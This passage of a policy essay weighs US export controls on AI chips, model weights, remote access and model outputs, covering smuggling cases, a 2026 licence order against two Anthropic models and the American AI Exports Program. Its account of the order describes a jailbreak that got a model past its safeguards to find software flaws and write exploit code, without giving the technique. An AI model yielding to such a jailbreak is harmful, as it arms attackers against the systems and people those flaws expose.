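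The requirement also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data centre needs a licence once it starts providing this much compute to such companies. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a website shows its visitors, are exempt.

The rule makes three other changes:

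- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt, subject to reporting.
- Contract chipmakers have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for certain foreign designers falls outside the controls.
- BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

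Officials had known about the rental gap for years, and the House of Representatives had already passed a bill to close it. The immediate cause of the rule seems to have been a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers and that the authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule appeared, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. BIS is part of Commerce, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was written by and at the direction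 of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

The rule may still let some Chinese customers rent chips. BIS describes its target as overseas data centres, so Chinese customers of a data centre in Virginia may not be covered. Tang and Tran consider remote use of chips inside the United States a harder legal problem, which the House bill was partly meant to settle. They also warned in February that customers can get around any threshold by splitting their work among many small rentals. If a customer could divide a job among ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower, and cloud companies would have to monitor many more innocent users. BIS has dealt with linked data centres, but a customer might still rent from several unconnected companies.

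### Smuggled and rented chips

The Megaspeed case shows both the value and the limits of counting chips. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors across Megaspeed's sites, which left about 50,000 unaccounted for. It would be very hard to compare imports with inventory in this way for copies of software. But investigators made the comparison after the chips had gone missing, and they still have to establish where the chips went.

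Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects this and other cases from indictments and press investigations. It converts different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a 2022 chip) that would provide the same computing power.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | About 80,000 | About 141,000 | $2.5 billion | US indictment |
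| Megaspeed | About 50,000 | About 111,000 | About $1.7 billion | Press investigation; US criminal inquiry |
| A broker known as William | 2,400 | 2,400 | $120 million at resale | Press investigation |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Not given | Plea deal |

The largest case involves a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, and others connected with the company. In the indictment, prosecutors allege that they sent servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, which passed most of them to China, including $510 million worth in April and May 2025. Reuters, cited by Feith, reported that the buyers of Super Micro servers included two Chinese universities with close ties to the army that were already on the Entity List.

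William's order, for a Chinese appliance company, was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. By contrast, Epoch AI's list includes a student with six chips. Some attempts fail. In another US case, over servers allegedly meant to pass through a Thai company, CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reported Nvidia's statement that the would-be smugglers had not passed its checks and had received no chips from it.

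Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is roughly a third of China's total AI compute, so smuggling increased the country's supply by about half. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter is detected, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion.

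Customs records provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out the chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025 are available to rent, so Chinese customers probably had little trouble finding a supplier. It is too early to say how much the November rule will reduce Chinese renting, since existing data centres have until February to get licences.

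### How far behind is China?

Despite the smuggling, China has much less compute than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that about 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including Chinese-made chips. It expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028.

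Export controls explain only part of this gap. The big American cloud companies would probably have bought more chips than their Chinese rivals anyway, and Beijing restricted imports of the H20 after Washington had allowed them again. The effect on chip manufacturing is easier to see. Since 2019, the United States has worked with the Netherlands to keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, out of China. Feith credits this with preventing Chinese factories from making the most advanced chips in quantity. Epoch AI likewise says that US controls limit Huawei's most important ways of increasing output.

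A compute shortage has not stopped Chinese open-weight models from catching up with closed American ones, as Fortune reported. This is evidence against the claim that compute determines who can train strong models. Feith would presumably answer that Chinese laboratories have relied on smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models, all of which he wants to restrict. The objection applies less to the other part of the argument, about running models, because a laboratory that can copy a good model cheaply still needs more chips to serve twice as many users.

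### A drone's processor and the legal threshold

An army may not need to run a model for millions of users, or even in a data centre. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The drone carried a computer from Nvidia's Jetson Orin family, which Nvidia sells for robots, drones and other small machines.

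One member of that family, the Jetson Orin NX, is small enough for this kind of drone. Nvidia advertises it as capable of up to 100 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. This figure relies on a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, and US rules don't count the shortcut. Without it, the speed is about 50 trillion operations a second:

50 × 8 = 400 TPP

The drone's Orin NX computer scores one-twelfth of the main licensing threshold in the October 2023 rules, which is 4,800 TPP. Some data-centre chips need a licence from 1,600 TPP upwards if their performance per unit of chip area is high enough, but the Orin NX is well below that too. Even the most powerful computer in the Orin family scores about 1,100 TPP. An H200 scores about 40 times as much as the Orin NX.

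BIS could lower the threshold, but the Russian case suggests this would not be enough. US sanctions on Russia already cover ordinary electronics regardless of performance, and the Nvidia computer still ended up in a Russian drone. Small computers are also cheap and easier to hide than servers.

Training the drone's vision model, which has to happen before the drone flies, usually takes a more powerful machine than the one on board. But a few processors can train the model in days, so a control that makes it hard to assemble a huge cluster does little to prevent this training.

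### Do targeting and surveillance need data-centre chips?

Defenders of chip controls can reply that a single drone is a poor test of military power. A commander who wants to compare satellite images, intercepted calls and thousands of past reports cannot do it on a computer the size of a bank card. In the November rule, BIS similarly argues that large amounts of compute can be used to train and run models that support military and intelligence work, including the development of advanced conventional weapons and cyber-espionage. Israel's first-night strikes on dozens of Iranian leaders, which Feith cites as an example, also involved combining a great deal of intelligence.

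The reply is reasonable, but Feith gives no figure for how many chips this work needs. A rough calculation suggests that a useful system could be small. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has about 1,100 gigabytes. At one byte per parameter, that is enough to hold an open-weight model with several hundred billion parameters, which could answer a headquarters' questions and draft its plans. The eight chips total about 127,000 TPP, or roughly 1 per cent of the limit in the November rule.

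An embargoed army would need a licence to import that server, and would probably not get one. But eight chips is a small order, even compared with the smuggling cases above. Chip controls are much better at restricting large quantities than at keeping out every server, and a determined military is likely to get priority for whatever chips its country has.

Larger uses of AI are more vulnerable to chip controls. If an army wants models to examine every hour of film from thousands of drones, or to give each of its units a planning assistant, its need for chips grows with the number of drones and units. Similarly, a state that wants a language model to read its whole population's messages needs more chips as the number of messages grows. Cheaper hardware can still support some surveillance. China, for example, had built large networks of cameras with facial recognition before the first chip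 controls in 2022. A shortage of advanced chips would more severely restrict the newer kind of surveillance that Feith describes, in which AI combines many records about each person.

Chips also offer a way to check on a customer after the sale. Cloud companies already measure what each customer uses and can cut off access. For chips that customers own, Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country some of its newer chips are in. Tang and Tran say that early versions of such technology are accurate only to within a few hundred miles, and Nvidia says its software cannot switch a chip off. Officials could still use the software to decide which missing chips to look for first.

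These controls would do much less to delay the mid-sized state that wants a targeting system. Because it is under no arms embargo, the November rule's limit on remote access does not apply to it. A state such as Indonesia or Brazil might need a licence to import advanced chips, but it could rent a few servers instead, and its drones could use computers far below the threshold.

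## The case for controlling model weights and access to models

Someone who uses an AI model to break into computers needs far less equipment than an army does to run Maven, because the model needs only a network and a target, not connections to drones, radars or guns. Supporters of controls on models therefore tend to start with cyber operations. The case for controlling the application layer is also weakest for these operations, because it rests on the assumption that a general model is not a weapon until someone connects it to other things.

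The AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose export controls on models, accept in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that such a model could give a hostile user real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems if its safeguards failed.

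Supporters also point out that only a few companies train the strongest models. Most of these companies keep the weights on computers they control and let customers use the models over the internet. A government can therefore deal with a few developers instead of thousands of buyers, and a developer can cut off a customer immediately, which isn't possible with a chip that has already shipped. Controls on access might even slow the spread of military systems that use other models, since a strong coding model can help an inexperienced team with integration.

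### Weights, access and outputs

Controls on models can apply to the weights, to remote access, or to the outputs, meaning the text and code a model returns. Anyone who has the weights can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model for as long as they like. With remote access, the customer sends requests to a model on someone else's computers, often through an API. The provider keeps the weights and can watch for misuse. But a user abroad might still obtain code for a missile guidance system this way, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out.

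*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that existing export law fits model weights best because they are the technology itself. However, if the weights never leave the developer's servers, a control on them mostly affects the developer's foreign employees and does not affect ordinary customers. Those employees include some of the researchers who would have to fix a dangerous model.

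### The January 2025 rule on weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the US control list as entry 4E091. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the entry covered the "parameters" (any values learned in training) of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The operation count included later training, such as fine-tuning a model for a particular job.

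A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and suppose a training run achieves 40 per cent of that:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

The threshold is equivalent to about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* put it at ten times the level of models such as GPT-4.

The threshold measured the compute used to train a model, not the model's abilities. As developers learn to get the same abilities from less compute, a fixed threshold misses more of the dangerous models. It could also miss a smaller model trained on the outputs of a larger one.

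Exporters needed a licence to send covered weights abroad, and officials would normally refuse one for China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. Companies based in the United States or 18 close partner countries could earn an exemption for transfers to those partners if they met 19 requirements. CSIS considered the requirements on protecting weights from theft the strictest. Such protection may be more useful than the licence itself, since licensing does not prevent theft.

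The rule exempted open-weight models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that nobody can practically contain weights once they are published. But the exemption also rewarded publication, because a foreign developer who had trained a model on American chips could escape the control by publishing the weights. CSIS warned that this might encourage open development in which China would lead.

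The Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but the text stayed in the regulations because BIS had not published a formal notice of withdrawal, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explained in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. Before BIS repealed the rule, the administration used a different legal power to restrict two American models.

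### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners who would use it to find and fix software weaknesses. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for developers to show their models to the government before release.

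Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak that got around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Sacks called the result of the jailbreak a working cyber weapon, but Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

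At 5:21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

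Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June to let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Fable 5 remained restricted until he lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to it the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on arrangements for future models, DW reported. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

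Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter blocks harmless coding requests more often too.

#### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for something. Commerce had often used such letters to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers this letter's breadth unprecedented.

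He cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The other was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported cyber abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the order applied to Canadians as well as Russians, and the firm knew of no precedent for using this ground worldwide.

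It was also unclear whether Anthropic exported anything when it let a foreigner use a model. Under BIS's long-standing opinions on cloud computing, remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The House bill on remote access suggests that many members thought BIS lacked power over such use.

Commerce might reply that access lets a rival copy a model through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because US rules let a foreigner in the country use a program without a licence, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the finished program. If the chance of reconstruction does not make that use an export, the chance of distillation probably should not make access to a model an export.

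Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick lifted the order a week later. When BIS restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres that November, it attached the licence requirement to the chips, which are clearly items it can control.

#### Evidence and process

In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same flaws as Fable 5. All the models it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the government published no evidence against it. If the tests are right, the order took away a widely used product while the ability that had alarmed officials remained available in other models.

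On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, had asked Lutnick whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them all by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had neither gone through nor needed an interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally help to review licence applications.

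Some critics suspected a political motive because Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to selective controls on a company the administration disliked. The claim that Anthropic was singled out became weaker on 26 June, when OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Still, neither company had a published standard to follow.

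Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS could be clearer within the existing system by identifying the technical features that worry it and putting models with those features in a temporary category on the control list, where every developer could see them.

### Who pays for a fast control?

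Anthropic withdrew two models within hours, whereas BIS took years to restrict the rental of advanced chips abroad. Enforcement also took few resources because officials had to deal with only one company. When a government discovers a serious new danger in a remotely hosted model, restricting access may be the fastest export control available.

The order took effect quickly partly because Anthropic didn't try to separate dangerous users from harmless ones. The partners using Mythos 5 to protect their own systems lost it for two weeks. CEPA, a think tank, says a measure designed to stop cyberattacks hurt the people who defend against them. Other customers had built the models into their own software, some of which called Fable 5 automatically. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to trace every such connection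 and check which foreign employees could use it, directly or indirectly.

A longer ban on foreign staff could have damaged American AI research. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count in which more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. Better identity checks would let a developer keep its American customers under a similar ban, but would not help its foreign staff or customers in allied countries.

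Foreign competitors used the episode in their marketing. The day after the order, China's Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and promised borderless access. A leading Japanese laboratory advertised a model free from "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these launches as a response to the order, but Z.ai must have trained its model beforehand, so the order can only have changed the timing and marketing. Their better evidence of lost trust is a Palantir post that urged customers worldwide to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

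An allied defence ministry has to plan for losing access to a model hosted in the United States, whatever the reason. The law professor Théodore Christakis argues that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them (*The Anthropic episode*), and he may be right about the motive. But if the ministry's headquarters depends on such a model, a dispute between the American government and the developer could disable part of its system in an afternoon, a risk the ministry can avoid by running a model on its own servers.

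William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls at the Commerce Department, describes a similar pattern with night-vision equipment and commercial satellites. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he argues that strict controls encourage buyers to accept other products, even inferior ones, and encourage other countries to develop them. He thinks loose controls are also dangerous, because some of what the United States sells will end up in China and Russia.

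### Controlling what a model writes

A narrower approach would leave the model available and control only its most dangerous outputs. US law may already do this. Just Security's article on outputs argues that the ITAR and the EAR cover certain technical information whether an engineer or a machine wrote it. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers with the help of an export-control specialist. Each model produced information that would probably need a licence under the ITAR in at least one category of weapon. The testers asked straightforward questions and used no jailbreaks. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the tests cannot show how much a real weapons programme would gain.

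A developer that also runs the model would probably count as the exporter, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. It could be liable in a civil case even if a user tricked the model. The exemption for public information may not protect the developer, because a model can combine scattered public facts into a design that nobody has published.

A developer would find it very hard to comply fully. A specialist may need hours to decide whether one technical document requires a licence, and the answer can depend on the reader's nationality and location. A chatbot has to respond in seconds to people who can lie about both. If the developer blocks everything that might be controlled, it will also block ordinary work in aerospace, manufacturing and computing. The Law Reform Institute's researchers therefore want the government to concentrate on the most sensitive subjects,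 tolerate some failures and consider whether foreign models can give the same answers.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Controls on closed models work only while buyers cannot download something just as good. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) used benchmark scores to estimate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cyber abilities alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind.

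If Epoch AI's figure applies to Mythos 5, an open-weight model should match its cyber abilities between early December 2026 and early January 2027. Even if the June order had stayed in force for five years, it would therefore have kept those abilities from outsiders for about six months, until they could download the open-weight model.

A government could instead restrict each new generation of models as it appeared. If the gap stayed at six months, an excluded buyer would still get every ability, but six months late. The gap might grow if restrictions on access also stopped Chinese developers from distilling American models. The gap would also matter more if those developers stopped publishing their best weights, which they are free to do.

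Supporters of model controls can reasonably answer that a few months matter a lot in cyber operations. The most dangerous model is the first one that can find previously unknown flaws. If defenders get it six months before attackers, they can repair many of those flaws, and an attacker who later downloads a similar model will find fewer of them. This was the purpose of giving Mythos 5 to selected defenders first. The approach works only if companies install the repairs, and it has to be repeated with each stronger model. The June order interrupted this work for two weeks by taking the model away from the defenders as well.

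A short lead matters much less in targeting. A tank looks the same to a camera six months later, and an army that can't use the newest language model can sort its reports with the previous one. NATO was still installing Maven a year after buying it, longer than either estimate of the open-weight gap. The mid-sized state that wants a targeting system could therefore start with an open-weight model and replace it with a better one before the rest of the system was ready. Controls on closed models would be more likely to hold back the state's intelligence service if it wanted the newest cyber abilities to break into dissidents' phones.

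## The case against new controls on AI software and data

Some opponents of new controls on AI software and data think existing law already covers the software and data worth controlling. Others think the United States gains more by selling its AI widely than by restricting it. A person can easily accept one argument and reject the other. For example, someone who trusts existing law may support refusing a licence for targeting software, while someone who wants to promote exports may prefer that the government help to sell it.

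### Flynn's workshop

Flynn (2020) gives the fullest version of the first argument in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

Flynn compares general-purpose AI software to a machinist's workshop. The software consists mostly of free code libraries, which programmers use to make specialised tools, such as a program that finds trucks in drone footage. They make each tool by training a general algorithm on data for one task, which in 2020 usually required an enormous set of hand-labelled examples.

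Flynn argued that controls on the software used to build AI systems would fail because companies had already put most of it online. Companies benefit from giving it away because outside programmers improve the code for free, new employees arrive already knowing how to use it, and it helps sell other products. They therefore have little reason to help officials stop it from being copied. Many of the underlying algorithms are also decades old and freely published.

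He expected such controls to hurt the United States as well. Small companies would struggle most with the paperwork. Limits on what colleagues could share might drive away foreign researchers, at a time when immigrants made up more than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers. The government's relations with AI companies were already fragile, as Google's withdrawal from Maven had shown.

Flynn considers highly specific AI software, trained algorithms and militarily sensitive datasets good targets for export controls, but says US rules already cover them. The Commerce Department's control list includes software specially designed for making or using controlled goods, and its entries on crime-control equipment could cover AI for censorship and surveillance. The US Munitions List, which sets out the arms subject to the ITAR, covers the data needed to train a general algorithm for a military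 task. If any gaps remained, he would extend the existing controls on particular users and uses.

Enforcement should also be easier for these tools, because a company that sells a finished program wants to prevent copying as much as the government does. Flynn's example is Palantir, which charged many thousands of dollars per user and required expensive updates. He thought narrow controls might even improve relations with AI researchers, many of whom did not want their work to help governments oppress people.

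Flynn therefore agrees with supporters of application-layer controls about what is worth restricting, but he does not think this requires new rules. He would put most of the effort into controlling chip-making equipment. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had 94 per cent of that market. One firm made the most advanced lithography machines, a few dozen a year at $116 million each, and they were hard to copy, steal or smuggle.

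Flynn warned that restricting chips without first restricting chipmaking equipment would push China to make its own chips. When US controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for China's TaihuLight supercomputer, Chinese engineers used a local design, and the machine was the world's fastest for two years. The United States has since restricted both chips and equipment. Epoch AI found that US controls limit Huawei's main ways of increasing output, which suggests that Flynn was right about the equipment.

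### One model now does many jobs

One of Flynn's premises no longer holds for large language models. He assumed that each specialised tool served one narrow purpose and could do nothing until someone trained it on data for that purpose. This is still roughly true of the vision model that draws Maven's yellow boxes, but Claude, a large language model, was used in Maven while civilian customers used it for office work and programming.

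A general-purpose model may not count as "specially designed" for any controlled item, even when an army uses it to plan strikes. Just Security notes that the debate about chips and model weights has largely left out how export law applies to the models' outputs.

Flynn's description of general-purpose software as open also needs updating. The strongest models are now closed, and their owners have good commercial reasons to prevent copying. The June order against Anthropic showed that a government can restrict such a model within hours, although doing so had serious drawbacks. Open-weight models still fit Flynn's description, and they are probably good enough for most of what an army headquarters needs.

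Even Palantir is a less clear example than it seemed, because the commercial platform behind Maven may be partly a specialised tool and partly general-purpose software for building other tools.

### Controlling the use instead of the software

Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf (2023), also writing for CSET, suggest a way around the problem of defining military AI. They argue that debates about export controls focus on lists of items and customers and neglect catch-all controls, which restrict exports based on how an item will be used. The United States created these controls in the early 1990s for widely available goods that could help someone build missiles or weapons of mass destruction.

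In one hypothetical example, a foreign company plans to send an American AI model to another organisation abroad. The model is not on any control list, but BIS suspects that it could help to develop a missile. BIS can tell the company that it now needs a licence, and would probably refuse it.

The US Persons Rule goes further, making it illegal for an American to use a downloaded Chinese model to help develop a biological weapon. Weinstein and Wolf see no conflict with the constitutional right to free speech, since the rule restricts a person's activities and not the publication of software or information. This gives the rule an advantage over Dagher's proposed control on training data, which had to exempt public datasets partly to avoid such a conflict.

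Americans also need permission under the ITAR to help foreigners develop, produce or use anything described on the Munitions List. If the mid-sized state hired an American engineer to connect an open-weight model to its artillery, the engineer would probably need a licence. In this case the law already restricts integration services, which supporters of application-layer controls consider one of the scarcest inputs.

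In December 2022, Congress also gave BIS the power to restrict Americans' support for any foreign "military, security, or intelligence service". The law had previously mentioned only military intelligence. Weinstein and Wolf thought the new power would be particularly useful if officials could not clearly define the AI that worried them in technical terms. When they wrote, the Biden administration had not said how or when it would use the power.

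The claim that existing law suffices is therefore ambiguous. BIS may not need new legislation, but it would still have to write a rule, decide which foreign services to cover and find staff to enforce it. Supporters of tighter controls on the application layer might ask for the same rule.

Weinstein and Wolf admit that these powers have limits. The older catch-all controls do not cover unlisted AI for an ordinary targeting system unless someone has reason to connect it with weapons of mass destruction or missiles. The United States also generally cannot stop foreigners abroad from working with foreign-made items outside its jurisdiction. The mid-sized state could therefore hire engineers from another country, as long as they did the work without American products.

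### Promoting exports

The second argument against new controls is that restrictions drive customers away without stopping the spread of AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) supports part of this argument. The London think tank argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, because smuggling is widespread and developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. China's DeepSeek, for example, built a competitive model through better memory management and synthetic (software-generated) training data. Chatham House expects people to find a way around any single point of control. It also says Washington's frequent policy changes have made it risky for friendly governments to depend on AI systems they do not control.

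But Chatham House wants more kinds of control. It suggests combining limits on training compute, restrictions on which queries people can run on a model, and identity checks for cloud customers, coordinated between allies. Evading all three would be harder than evading one. The proposal does not mention battle-management software or military data, so it is weak evidence against controlling them.

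Hoefer (2025), a Washington government-relations strategist, warns in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul* that sweeping or unpredictable controls could lead allies to develop AI without the United States. But he too would concentrate controls on high-risk uses such as military applications and surveillance.

The Trump administration has gone further than arguing against restrictions, and actively promotes exports. In July 2025 the president created the American AI Exports Program through an executive order, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). The order asks groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a package with five layers:

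1. Chips, servers, cloud services and other infrastructure
2. Data pipelines and labelling systems
3. AI models
4. Security for the models and systems
5. Applications for particular uses

The second and fifth layers include much of what supporters of application-layer controls would restrict. The order's examples of applications were civilian, such as healthcare and agriculture. The Commerce Department's April 2026 invitation for proposals, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), added defence to the examples.

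The call also shows how much the government values integration. Americans must normally own and control at least 51 per cent of the company that owns a package's AI model. But a package can use an open-weight model from a friendly country if a company that meets the ownership test handles deployment, integration, fine-tuning and support. Applicants usually don't have to name the local firms that will do integration and maintenance in the buyer's country, though those firms cannot come from a "country of concern" such as China.

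Companies in the programme can get diplomatic help, faster reviews of their export licences and referrals for federal loans, guarantees and insurance. They must still obey export controls, and the government does not promise them a licence or any money. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* supports the programme but considers its funding too uncertain. The US Export-Import Bank had about $100 billion available to lend in September 2025, but none of it was reserved for AI. The institute wants the government to reserve about $75 billion from the bank and another federal lender.

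The US AI export program received 78 applications, three times as many as officials had expected (IANS, 2026, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*). In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups for the program, now called American SI Exports, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). From 30 November companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering all five layers.

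Salesforce, a business software company, announced its place in the programme on 19 November, the day BIS's rule on foreign data centres took effect. Both the programme and BIS belong to the Commerce Department. The two policies can coexist, since the rule is aimed mainly at Chinese companies and the programme seeks customers elsewhere. But the mid-sized state could be one of those customers, and American diplomats might offer it data pipelines and military applications that another policy would make harder for it to buy.

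### Would companies make these sales anyway?

The number of applications does not show that the programme will create new exports. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) points out that AI companies' existing sales channels seem to work well. Companies could therefore accept government help they did not need, and the government could take credit for sales that would have happened anyway.

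Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme should be kept but made more strategic. They object that the government has left the main decisions to industry and has not said which countries matter most or what those countries want. They would favour serious customers in geopolitical "swing states" and require basic safeguards, including checks on customers and measures against chip smuggling.

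They also identify two difficulties that better management would not remove. Deals that need government support are the most likely to fail commercially, because companies already pursue promising deals on their own. The countries where American and Chinese suppliers compete most closely also often least want to depend on either.

### Does a continuing supplier have influence?

Supporters of exports often say that a supplier who stays involved keeps some influence over the customer. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Winter-Levy described leverage as a middle course between tight control and wide diffusion. He noted that people who favour control tend to expect dramatic advances in AI soon, while many who favour diffusion expect slower progress.

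The influence comes from the difficulty of changing suppliers. Once an army has connected its sensors to a data pipeline and trained its staff, replacing the system could take years. The army also depends on the supplier for repairs, retrained models and perhaps renewed software keys, so the supplier's government can block the next update or attach conditions to it. The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* argues that these relationships deepen over time, and that the rules built into the original system tend to outlast the contract. If the United States had refused the sale, the army might have bought from China, leaving Washington without this influence. Alibaba and Huawei already market "AI in a box", which bundles chips, cloud services and trained models, according to CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025).

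Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the June order strengthened other countries' desire for AI they control themselves. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led foreign customers to look for alternatives to US technology. He reports that 46 countries are now funding about 135 of their own AI projects. Many of these presumably began before the order, so the count is better evidence of existing distrust than of the order's effect.

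Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the order showed officials no longer cared about the programme's strategy (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Hoefer told Axios that the order might be a one-off.

Influence of this kind is hard to use more than once. If Washington blocks an update to stop one army from misusing its system, other armies will want software that works without American updates. Poland has already insisted on a closed installation that Palantir cannot access remotely. Even if a supplier learned of misuse, it might hesitate to lose a valuable contract. The America First Policy Institute's main historical example, the success of Europe's GSM mobile-phone standard, concerns market share, not whether a supplier can restrain a customer's army or police.

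### Four questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement between those who would control the application layer, chips or models, and those who want no new controls on AI software and data, comes down to four questions:

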